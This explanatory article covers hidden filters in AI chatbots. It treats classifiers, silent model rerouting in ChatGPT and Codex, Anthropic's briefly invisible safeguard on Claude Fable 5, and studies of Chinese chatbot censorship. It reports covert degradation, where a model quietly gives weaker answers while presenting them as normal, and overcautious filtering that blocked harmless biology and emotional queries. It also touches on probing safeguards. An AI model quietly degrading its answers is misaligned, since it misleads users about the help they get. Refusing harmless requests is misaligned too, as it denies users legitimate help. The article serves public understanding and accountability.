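# How users learn about and evade hidden filters in AI systems

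## What is a hidden filter, and where does it sit in an AI system?

A hidden filter is a layer in an AI service that blocks, alters, reroutes or weakens a request or an answer, and that the company behind the service does not fully disclose to the user. The user may not know that the filter exists, what its rules are, that it acted in a given case, or what it changed. The most familiar setting is the chatbot, which is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write an answer piece by piece. Companies put filters around these models to keep them from helping with weapons or cyberattacks, to take more care with users in distress, or, in China, to keep out certain political content as the law requires.

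Researchers who study censorship, social media and platform markets have names for how people respond to a system like this. Users build a folk theory, their own explanation of how the opaque system works. Some attempt circumvention, which means reaching the blocked content by rewording, using a technical tool or taking another route. Some use several competing services at once (multi-homing). Some give up lawful speech or searches because they fear the consequences or are unsure of them, which is called a chilling effect.

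### One message, step by step

Suppose a woman with flu types, "I've lost count of my paracetamol today. How much is dangerous?" She wants to know whether to skip the next tablet. Someone planning an overdose could type the same words, so a service has some reason to handle them with care. The route below is a composite, because services differ in which steps they use.

Her message first meets a classifier, a program that scores a text for a type of risk and triggers an action when the score passes a threshold. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, builds its classifiers. Staff write rules about what falls inside and outside the guarded subject, develop training examples from those rules, and train a smaller AI system on the examples. Screening can also run in two passes, as in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.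 A probe that uses little compute examines the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it works through a conversation, and sends anything suspicious to a stronger classifier.

The check may cover more than the words she typed. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers on its Fable models review everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results, so text that the user never wrote can trigger a block. The woman doesn't see any of this scoring. The answer starts as usual unless her score goes over the threshold, in which case what she sees depends on the action the company has chosen.

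One such action is prompt rewriting, in which the service changes or adds to the request before the model reads it. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published standing instructions for one of its models, lists six reminders or warnings, such as "cyber_warning" and "ethics_reminder", that the company may send to the model when a classifier fires or some other condition is met. The reminder for long conversations goes at the end of the user's message, so the model reads a longer message than the user wrote.

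OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier chats. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious risk. If the woman with flu had written about despair in an earlier chat, a note about it might now accompany her question about tablets. An added reminder or note may not appear in her chat window, in which case she would notice, at most, that the answer turned cautious sooner than she expected.

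The service may also hand a user's question to another model. The new model is usually less capable or stricter than the one the user chose, in which case the switch is called a fallback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the technical report that accompanied the model, describes two treatments. In the company's own apps, the request moves automatically to another Claude model and the user is notified. In the programming interface, which developers use to build their own products, the default is to block the request and give a category of reason. The developer then decides what happens next and, largely, whether the product's users are told. ChatGPT decides message by message whether to switch models, and names the active model when the user asks, according to a statement by its head, Nick Turley, reproduced in Willison (2025).

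The methods described so far sit around the model. A company can also change how the model itself behaves, most obviously by training it to refuse, which means openly declining a request. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025), an audit of chatbots around two elections in 2024, calls a layer on top of the model "active" moderation and further training of the model "passive" moderation. Two subtler tools are steering vectors, which shift the model's activations as it writes to push the answer in a chosen direction, and a light form of fine-tuning, which adjusts a small part of the model's parameters. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reported that Anthropic's original system card for Fable 5 listed both as ways to quietly make the model less useful for building rival frontier models, and that Anthropic dropped this policy after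 protests.

For the woman with flu, a change inside the model could take two forms that are easy to confuse. One is partial compliance, a vague or general answer that leaves out what she asked for, with no notice that anything was withheld. She might get advice to rest, drink water and follow the instructions on the packet, but no number. The other is covert degradation, in which the service deliberately gives her a weaker answer and presents it as a normal one. She can at least notice a missing number, but a covertly degraded answer may show no sign of the change. The response can also depend on her account. OpenAI sets its Astra model to refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company judges higher risk, so two people can type the same words and get different responses.

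An output classifier may check the model's answer while the model is writing it. An input check alone would miss some forbidden content because a model can produce it in reply to a question that looks harmless, as Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues point out in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. If the classifier blocks the answer, the user sees it stop in the middle.

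Sometimes a filter removes an answer that the user has already started reading. Chatbots display text as they produce it, because people dislike waiting, so the first sentences can be on the screen before the check finishes. If the check blocks the answer, the service deletes those sentences and shows an error message instead. Filters are rarely more noticeable than this. A user who sees half an answer about her tablets vanish knows that something intervened, but not what in the answer triggered it.

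### Four things a service can hide

A company decides separately whether to disclose a filter's existence, its rules, its use on a particular request and its effect on the answer, so a filter can be partly secret and partly public. The cases below show how much these decisions can differ. In the last case, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini responded to election questions with a fixed message, which in Copilot was "Looks like I can't respond to this topic."

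| Case | Does the user learn that the filter exists? | What its rules are? | That it acted on this request? | What it changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback on Claude Fable models | Yes, from a help page | Subject areas only | Yes, from a notice | In part: a label names the model that answered |
| ChatGPT's safety routing, September 2025 | Yes, from an advance announcement | Only that it covers sensitive and emotional topics | If the user asks | If the user asks, the name of the model |
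| Fable 5's first limit on AI development work | Yes, from the system card | Subject area, with examples | No | No |
| Copilot and Gemini on elections, 2024 | The fixed message implies it | No; the decisions were closed to outside researchers | Yes, from the message | Yes: the whole answer is missing |

Disclosure in the first column takes little effort, but it can reach very few people. The paragraph about Fable 5's invisible limit was in a 319-page system card, and someone who got a poorer answer would have had to know about the document, find the paragraph and guess that it applied. Whether such people "knew" about the filter depends partly on the definition, but most did not know about it in the sense that matters for behaviour.

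Even fairly open companies hold back details in the second column. When OpenAI announced its routing, it gave signs of acute distress as the example, and heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger a switch. The Decoder then reported a user's technical review in which harmless emotional or personal messages often went to the stricter model. The review is one person's testing and gives no rate, but it illustrates how users are left to work out the real rule by experiment when a company states it loosely.

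### Where the blocks sit in five Chinese chatbots

Company documents describe what a filter should do, but outside measurements are rarer. The most detailed is by Ablove and colleagues, who presented it at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026. They tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao (ByteDance), Kimi (Moonshot AI) and Qwen (Alibaba). With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 politically sensitive questions and put each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, for a total of 240. During one week of March 2025, a program typed every question into every service five times, at a human pace and in a fresh chat each time. The team recorded what appeared on the screen and the traffic between the browser and the service, so they could tell at what stage a block happened.

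All five services blocked at the input and at the output. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also blocked after a web search had returned its results and before the answer began. The amount of blocking varied widely, even though the companies work under the same laws. Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. About 89% of Doubao's blocks and 74% of Qwen's came at the input, while 79% of Baidu-Chat's and 62% of DeepSeek's came at the output.

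A filter's position matters to the user because input and output blocks behave very differently. Input blocking was almost always consistent. Qwen blocked 33 questions at the input on all five attempts, and DeepSeek, Kimi and Doubao were just as consistent. The researchers saw only one input block from Baidu-Chat. Output blocking was erratic. Of the 349 questions that met an output block at least once, only 29 met one on all five attempts. Output blocks vary because the filter reacts to the model's answer, which changes slightly each time. DeepSeek frequently blocked answers to "Who is the leader of China?" because almost any answer contains the name Xi Jinping.

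The blocks also varied in how much they revealed to users. When DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen blocked an output, the user sometimes saw part of the answer before an error message replaced it. Baidu-Chat could leave a word or two of the answer on the page and cut off the rest. Doubao ended with a sentence of apology that read like any other reply, although a small pop-up suggested changing the subject. DeepSeek's input block came with no warning, and the researchers needed the recorded traffic to tell it from a refusal by the model.

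The team chose the questions to provoke censorship, so the figure of 186 out of 240 doesn't measure how often Baidu-Chat blocks an ordinary person's questions. The study was designed to find overt blocking and may have missed filters that only soften an answer. All five services have also changed since. A smaller check in February 2025, from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, found the same pattern of input blocking, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of the main test location. The counts don't apply outside China, where the topics and legal pressure are different. The layout of the filters is broadly similar there, though, since Anthropic describes checks on both inputs and outputs, and Stanusch and colleagues found signs of a separate blocking layer in Copilot.

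### What users can mistake for a filter

A filter, meaning a separate layer, is only one of several possible reasons an AI system might reply "Sorry, I can't answer that" to a delicate question.

A refusal that the model learned in training is the hardest to distinguish from a filter's block. Doubao's external filter returned "Sorry, I can't answer your question", while the model's own refusals sometimes read "I can't answer this question" and invited the user to ask something else. Users couldn't reliably tell the two apart from the wording. Repeating the question was a better test in the data of Ablove and colleagues. Questions that triggered a trained refusal did so in only about three of five attempts on average, while most questions blocked by an input filter were blocked all five times. But few people ask the same question five times in fresh chats, and an irregular pattern proves little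 because output filters are also inconsistent.

A usage limit can look like censorship if it takes effect right after a sensitive question. Kimi allowed so few free questions that the researchers had to start a new browser session for each one, and their program checked for rate limits on every service so that it could ask again later. A user without such a program, whose allowance runs out right after a question about Tiananmen Square, may well conclude that the question was censored.

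Filters and technical faults can be mistaken for each other. One Qwen block message began "There was an issue connecting to Qwen2.5-Max" and then warned about inappropriate content, so anyone who read only the first sentence would blame the network. A slow browser could have caused Baidu-Chat's cut-off answers, but the researchers ruled that out because answers to particular questions were cut off run after run.

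Answers also vary by chance. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a fuller answer one day and a thinner one the next without anyone intervening. This variation can also mix with deliberate training. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen five times, in Simplified Chinese, why the foreign minister Qin Gang had been dismissed. Four answers cited the official account and reports of an extramarital affair. The fifth denied that he had been dismissed and described a normal rotation of officials. They attribute the odd answer to training that took hold only some of the time, which seems right because the answer closely follows an official tone. Someone who asked only once and got the fifth answer would have had no sign that anything was unusual.

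### Why most flagged messages are harmless

A false positive is a harmless request that a filter treats as harmful. False positives are common even with an accurate classifier, because harmful requests are rare.

Take a million messages of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful messages and 999,900 harmless ones. Let the filter catch 99% of the harmful messages and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. It flags 99 harmful messages and 9,999 harmless ones, 10,098 altogether, and the harmful share of the flagged pile is

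99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%.

So about 99% of flagged messages are harmless, even though the filter is "99% accurate" on both groups. It still misses only 1% of harmful messages and flags only 1% of harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common harmful messages are. If 1 in 100 were harmful, the same filter would flag 9,900 messages of each kind out of a million, and half of its flags would be correct.

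The rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, in the spirit of OpenAI's description of sensitive conversations, where hundreds of millions of safe interactions surround much rarer cases that call for caution. Over a month of traffic to its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model, Anthropic measured that its two-stage system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, a twentieth of the 1% assumed above. At that error rate, with the rest of the example unchanged, the filter flags about 500 harmless messages and 99 harmful ones, so about 83% of the flagged messages are still harmless. To bring that share down to half, the filter could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless message in 10,000.

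Companies may also accept false positives on purpose. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The block included, as a safety margin, requests the company considered very likely benign, because it reasoned that a single serious misuse could be catastrophic. When it retrained the classifier in August 2026, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. The company expected the change to affect everyday questions, such as how to interpret lab results or understand symptoms, which people like the woman with flu ask.

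## What happened when hidden filters in AI products became known?

Between September 2025 and June 2026, OpenAI twice and Anthropic once had to explain themselves to customers who had found out that a filter could send their requests to a different model or weaken the answers. The companies had published some information about all three filters beforehand, but many customers still felt that the company had been hiding something from them.

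### ChatGPT's safety router, September 2025

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI published its plans for the next 120 days of safety work, much of which concerned teenagers and people in crisis. ChatGPT already had a router that picked a model for each message, choosing between quick chat models and slower reasoning models that work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI now planned to send "some sensitive conversations" to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". It argued that reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests and had better resisted prompts meant to trick them.

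According to The Decoder, many users at the time had grown attached to GPT-4o, an older model with a warm manner, and complained that its successor, GPT-5, was cold. People this familiar with a model's manner are well placed to notice when a different model answers.

By late September, users had noticed the switching. One documented a switch as it happened, and others got similar results. They identified the substitute model as "gpt-5-chat-safety", a name that OpenAI's post had not mentioned. A user known as Lex, whose technical review found harmless personal messages going to this model, also found that questions about the model's own persona or awareness triggered a switch. A second model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", seemed to receive prompts that might be asking for something illegal. If so, the router was covering a subject that OpenAI's post had not raised.

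Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied on social media in a text that Willison reproduced. He described the router as a test and compared it to the way ChatGPT already passed harder questions to a model that thinks for longer. The engineering may well be similar, but the comparison doesn't address why people were angry. People who ask a hard question usually lose very little when a slower, more careful model answers it, but those who picked GPT-4o for its manner lose that manner when a stricter model takes over in the middle of a personal conversation.

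Users could ask ChatGPT which model was active, but they had to suspect a switch first. The router also chooses a model for each message, so the question might be answered by a different model from the one that wrote the earlier reply. Lex's finding about questions on the model's persona makes this problem worse, because asking which model is active is close to asking about its persona.

Turley did not say how many messages the router moved. The users' tests can't show this either, because the users tried messages that might trigger a switch and did not sample ordinary conversations.

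Many of the complaints came from paying subscribers. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, quoted one who objected to "silent overrides" and called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". Nield compared the experience to watching television with the parental controls locked on in a house with no children. OpenAI had announced the routing and its new parental controls in the same post, so it isn't surprising that adults felt the company was treating them like teenagers.

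Subscribers also accused OpenAI of giving them inferior models, while OpenAI presented the reasoning model as more helpful. Both could be right, because a model can respond better to someone in danger and still be worse to talk to for someone who is only sad or is writing a sad story.

OpenAI responded to the complaints with an explanation, but Turley's reply offered no way to turn the routing off. A month later, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had updated the default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. It reported 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its desired behaviour. In principle, a default model that handles distress better reduces the need for routing to a stricter model.

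### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

Codex is OpenAI's tool for writing, testing and correcting code. On February 5, 2026, the company released a new model for it, GPT-5.3-Codex, with what Fortune (2026) called unusually tight controls. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous abilities. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit serious software flaws without human help. OpenAI applied the label because it couldn't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised that decision in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*.

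On launch day, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) told customers that automated monitors would look for signs of suspicious activity, and that developers doing security work "may be impacted by these mitigations". The post didn't mention that an older model might answer in place of the one the customer had chosen. A reader could take "impacted" to mean refusals, delays or extra paperwork instead.

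A week later, a subscriber to the Pro plan found out and described what happened in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News. The subscriber wrote that Codex had worked normally since the morning of February 12, but in the afternoon it suddenly became much slower and had a "very different feeling". The subscriber turned on Codex's detailed logs, which record data returned by OpenAI's servers. An entry from that evening listed the model as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11", a version of the older GPT-5.2.

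The Pro subscriber could settle the question because the tool kept a log and the subscriber knew how to read it. Slowness alone would have been poor evidence, since a sudden slowdown could have meant busy servers. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user had complained that the new model itself felt about three times slower than its predecessor, and hoped this was just a launch-day problem.

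OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for Codex users, explains that classifiers looked for signs of suspicious cyber activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at such work. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no number. When it wrote the page, only the latest test version of the command-line program notified users of a reroute, and the company promised notices in its other Codex products within days. The filter was therefore running before most affected users could learn about it, except by reading their logs.

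Two other problems made the silence more harmful. The system often judged whole accounts rather than single requests, so a programmer whose account looked suspicious could lose the newer model even for work unrelated to security. A bug also made the system flag some users for cyber abuse by mistake, though OpenAI appears to have fixed it quickly. Users who don't know they were flagged can't report the error, and a programmer who notices only that the tool is a bit worse that day is more likely to blame the tool than to suspect a filter.

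OpenAI's remedy was to notify users and let them regain GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity under the Trusted Access programme. Users could also report mistaken reroutes, and OpenAI said it would move to checking individual requests in most cases. The subscriber who had found the reroute later wrote that it was happening again despite the verification. The subscriber also claimed to notice "pretty quickly" when the model changed, which may be true, but by then they had already confirmed one switch and were watching for the next.

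A user on OpenAI's forum accused the company of taking access away through "false triggers about cybersecurity". The user also believed OpenAI had been testing different Codex models on people without telling them, but offered no evidence. This suspicion is understandable once users learn that the model named on the screen might not be the one answering.

### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its launch announcement listed three areas in which classifiers would intervene and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train another model). The company promised to tell the user every time this happened.

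The announcement left out a fourth area. Section 1.5 of the system card described safeguards against "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as the systems that run a model's initial training, the infrastructure for spreading training over many machines, and the design of specialised chips. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay written the day after the release, quotes the section in full. According to the card, these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable would keep answering instead of handing the request to another model, but its effectiveness would be limited "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning".

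Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 3 requests in 10,000, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. For nearly everyone, that is close to nothing. For the few organisations concerned, it could be a lot. Suppose that 0.1% of organisations received all of the interventions and that each sent an average amount of traffic. The share of their requests affected would be

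0.03% ÷ 0.1% = 30%.

Companies that build AI models probably send far more traffic than average, which would lower the share. But the overall figure is a poor measure of how the safeguard affected the people it targeted.

The blogger Jonathon Ready spotted the passage and wrote about it. Willison shared it that night, adding that this seemed to be the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the backlash began within hours of the release.

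The critics were angry about two separate things. The first was that Anthropic was holding back its best model from other people's AI research. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, argued that a company worried about AI speeding up its own development should stop using its top model for that work and let everyone else use it. Anthropic had done the reverse, which Howard thought would let the frontier advance and widen the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, mocked the effect on medical research: "Sorry, I'm becoming a bit dumb when it comes to the AI part".

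The other complaint was that users weren't told. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on openly available models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model which gets less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned AI". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly.

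The word "sabotage" goes further than the card, which described weaker help with certain work, said that Claude would "still respond helpfully", and didn't mention planting errors. But users couldn't check where the weakening stopped. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reports that its author asked many friends in AI safety research whether their projects would trigger the safeguard. Almost none could tell, and they were very hesitant to use Fable as a result. The filter was meant for 0.03% of traffic, but it also put off researchers whose work was close to the forbidden area and may never have triggered it.

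Anthropic explained in the card that it set the limit because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned the use of Claude to develop competing models, but such a ban mostly restrains people who intend to obey it. A spokesperson later added a national security reason, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that the safeguards kept Claude from helping foreign adversaries optimise their own chips.

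Anthropic didn't explain in the card passage why the safeguard had to be invisible. It gave a reason only when it reversed the policy, in a statement from its developer account quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", the company wrote, and making them robust takes time. The reasoning seems to be that a visible block shows a person trying to get past it whether each attempt worked, so the filter has to cover a wide margin around the forbidden subject, and that margin catches harmless requests. On this reasoning, an invisible filter can be narrower because it gives no such feedback, and Anthropic could release the model sooner "with very few false positives".

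The argument that secrecy benefits ordinary users is serious, but its weak point is the claim about false positives, which nobody outside the company could check. Users also can't report false positives when the filter is hidden. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* notes that Anthropic's earlier filters had often flagged harmless requests, and that they improved partly because annoyed users reported the mistakes.

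On Wednesday, June 10, one day after the release, Anthropic reversed its decision. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right", a spokesperson said. Users would now see when a flagged request went to Opus 4.8, as they did for requests on cybersecurity and biology, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic warned that users might encounter more false positives while it refined the classifiers, which follows from its own argument.

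Anthropic stopped applying the limit silently but kept it in place, so Howard's objection still stood. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Lambert, who had asked on release day why AI research didn't simply get a visible classifier like the other areas, credited the company for the quick change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

As part of the reversal, Anthropic (2026) revised the system card on June 11, replacing the description of the invisible safeguard with one of the visible fallback. A changelog notes the replacement, but readers now have to rely on other people's copies of the first version to learn how the original safeguard worked. Some press accounts are unreliable on this point. Quiroz-Gutierrez, for instance, wrote that Fable would silently default to a less capable model, but the original card expressly ruled out switching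 models. The fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology did switch models, but they came with a notice from the start.

### Did anyone detect the Fable safeguard from its answers?

Users discovered both of OpenAI's reroutes while using the products, whereas Ready learned of Anthropic's safeguard from a document. None of the critics Goldman and Willison quote pointed to an answer weakened by the safeguard.

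*Anthropic's Fable 5 Silent Sabotage Mode*, a post by a heavy user of language models, describes the closest thing to a detection. Fable had disappointed the user, who planned to try again the next day in case they were using it wrong. Then they read Ready's post and connected it with their poor results. The safeguard was probably not the cause, because if just 1 Fable answer in 100 disappoints for ordinary reasons, such answers outnumber those affected by the safeguard by more than 30 to 1. There was also a recent example of poor results with a different cause, as developers had complained earlier in the year that quiet changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had made it worse.

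The way the filters worked explains much of the difference. When a service passes a request to another model, that model's name may appear in a log, and it has its own speed and style. The Fable safeguard kept the same model under the same name and made it somewhat less useful on certain tasks. Users could recognise this from the answers only if they knew how well Fable did the same task without the safeguard, and the public had never had access to that version.

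Users may not notice even a change of model. After Anthropic made the safeguard visible, a commenter on the essay about it reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking doubtful mathematics in a machine learning paper. The commenter found the quality of the work high and would not have known about the switch without the notice. The Codex subscriber, by contrast, found the difference between two models "apparent". The two users had different tasks and different pairs of models, so their accounts don't show how noticeable a switch usually is.

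Anthropic announced the removal of the Fable safeguard a day after the release and began the change that week, so users had only days to notice something that affected 3 requests in 10,000. Nobody had time for a careful comparison, so we can't conclude that the safeguard was undetectable.

The reaction also had little to do with how many requests the filter affected. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, which Lambert quotes, more than 95% of Fable sessions had no fallback, so up to 5% could have had visible ones. Sessions and traffic are different units, but the visible filters almost certainly affected many more people than the invisible one. Users complained that the visible filters were oversensitive. Lambert also found them frustrating but thought Anthropic was within its rights to use them, and saved harsh criticism for the hidden filter.

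### Where things stand in late 2026

Both companies now tell users more about individual interventions. Anthropic's current models, Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, all use the visible fallback, and the limit on frontier AI development remains. Anthropic says this limit covers a narrow set of tasks, and it now includes writing low-level code for certain non-standard chips. Blocked requests on frontier AI development and biology go to Claude Opus 5, and those on offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. The conversation then stays on the Opus model until the user changes it back. If users turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation and they choose what to do next.

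OpenAI has moved in the same direction for cybersecurity and biology. ChatGPT and Codex can show a notice while an extra check runs, and OpenAI tells users in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that the notice doesn't mean they have broken the rules. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, developers who use the programming interface get an explicit error code when the system blocks a request as suspicious, and they can appeal if they lose access to a model by mistake. If an organisation doesn't give OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, one user's actions can cause the whole organisation to lose access.

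Users still can't see everything that affects them. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page, from June 2026, said that a run of risky-looking requests could lead to extra checks on every request from the account for a while, whatever the subject. The checks applied across products, so a programmer's work in Codex could slow down an unrelated conversation in ChatGPT. The notice would show that a check was running, but the programmer might struggle to guess that last week's code was the reason.

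Anthropic, which once cited probing as a reason for secrecy, now also responds to it by charging for some refusals. If its classifiers for biology, distillation or frontier AI development stop a request before the model has produced any output, the customer still pays for the request. The company says this policy is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Anthropic limits the charge to these areas because its false positive rates are lowest there. A researcher whose harmless question is flagged by one of these filters will now see the block, and may also pay for it.

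## Do users notice that they are being filtered?

At first, the Codex subscriber noticed only that the tool felt slow and different, and a filter was just one possible cause. Users of any service with hidden filters face the same uncertainty with every answer. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether a filter acted and whether the user suspects one.

| | The user suspects a filter | The user suspects nothing |
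|---|---|---|
| **A filter acted** | Noticed: a programmer finds the wrong model's name in a log | Missed: a reader takes a censored answer for a complete one |
| **No filter acted** | False alarm: a user blames censorship for an ordinary mistake | Rightly unsuspected: a user takes an ordinary mistake for what it is |

To know how well users notice filters, we need two rates: how often they suspect a filter when there is one, and how often they suspect one when there isn't. The first rate isn't enough because someone who blames censorship for every poor answer catches 100% of the filtered ones. If filtering is rare, even a skilled user's suspicions can be mostly wrong. Suppose a filter affects 50 answers out of 1,000, and the user notices 80% of those but also suspects 5% of the other 950. The user then has 40 correct suspicions and about 48 false alarms.

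News about a filter can make users suspect it more often, both when it has acted and when it hasn't. The disappointed Fable user, for instance, blamed the safeguard only after reading about it, though the answers were the same as before. A notice or a log entry makes users better at telling filtered answers from unfiltered ones, while a scandal may only make them more suspicious.

### Refusals are easier to spot than wrong answers

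How much filtering users miss depends partly on what a filtered answer looks like. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine language models, four from China and five from the United States, 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked. They asked nearly every model the full set in 100 separate conversations.

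They counted refusals separately from "completely inaccurate" answers, which failed to convey the key parts of the correct answer. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to mention that she was a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her.

The Chinese models refused far more often than the American ones. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while no American model refused more than 2.8%. The two groups differed much less in how often they gave inaccurate answers. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were at about 8%, within the 6% to 10% range of OpenAI's GPT models.

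A wrong answer is therefore a much weaker sign of filtering than a refusal. DeepSeek refused about 13 times as often as the American model that refused most, but it was completely inaccurate only two to four times as often as the GPT models. Models without Chinese censorship also get these questions wrong fairly often, so a user can't infer much from a wrong DeepSeek answer alone.

The inaccurate answers took three forms. Some disputed the question's premise, such as one reply that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the main point. Asked about internet censorship, a Chinese model answered that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" but did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Still others were made up. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate,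 as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

Anyone who knows who Liu was will notice that the last answer is filtered. But a student who asks because the name is new to them gets a fluent sentence giving a nationality and a profession, with no apology or error message to suggest that anything is missing. The people best able to notice the filter tend to lose the least from it because, as Pan and Xu point out, politically informed users may ask sensitive questions largely to test the system, while less informed users ask because they want to know.

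Even an expert who recognises a false answer can't be sure that censorship caused it. Pan and Xu note that such answers can also be hallucinations, which are falsehoods that a model produces when its training data contains too little about a subject. Decades of censorship have removed a lot of material from the Chinese internet, so the subjects a company might filter are often those its model's training data covers least.

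Users can also fail to recognise filtering when the subject seems harmless. DeepSeek refused when Pan and Xu asked it for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong may have been the reason. A tourist would notice the refusal but would have little reason to suspect political censorship.

DeepSeek's R1 model offers another way to look for missing content, because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared the two. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China and asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each. For each topic they then calculated

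relevance score = (topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the reasoning) × 100.

A score of zero means that the model wrote about the topic in its reasoning but used none of the topic's words in its answer. This happened with 72 topics, about 11%. By this measure, such omissions were six times as common as obvious blocks, since only 12 topics led to an error message or a blank reply. None of 20 comparison topics unrelated to Chinese politics led to either.

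But the score is a crude measure. A polite refusal that doesn't repeat the topic would also score zero, even though a user would probably notice it, and an answer that names the topic but leaves out everything important about it would pass. Different definitions of refusal explain much of the gap between Pan and Xu's 36% refusal rate for DeepSeek and the 2% here. Pan and Xu included apologies, while Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blanks as hard refusals.

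To look for subtler omissions, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's answer as the expected answer. For topics about particular events, "transparency" was among the words that most often appeared in V3's answer but not in R1's. Some of these differences must arise because the two models write differently, but a user who sees only R1's answer has nothing to compare it with.

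Both studies tested models through the API, without users. They found a lot of filtering that users could miss, but did not measure how much of it users notice.

### What people notice

The most detailed evidence about people comes from Facebook's news feed, which shows each user only some of their friends' posts. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They asked each one to imagine that a friend called Sarah had shared a public post, and to say whether it would appear in their feed. Of the 40 users, 25 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook left anything out.

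These 25 participants had noticed missing posts but thought they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. The researchers then showed them everything their friends had posted next to what Facebook had shown them. Several discovered that friends they had believed silent had been posting all along, and one had taken a friend's silence as a sign that the two weren't close. Someone who gets a vague answer from a chatbot could similarly blame the way they asked.

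The other 15 participants knew about the filter, mostly because they had worked it out themselves. Twelve had compared how often different friends appeared in their feed, or had compared the feed with friends' own pages. Seven reasoned that they had so many friends that the feed had to be selective, and only three had learned of the filter from other people or the news. On average, the aware group used Facebook 27 times a day and the unaware group 7 times. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group were aware, probably because Facebook showed them how many people each post reached. Awareness did not vary noticeably with years of membership or with the share of friends' posts that Facebook hid.

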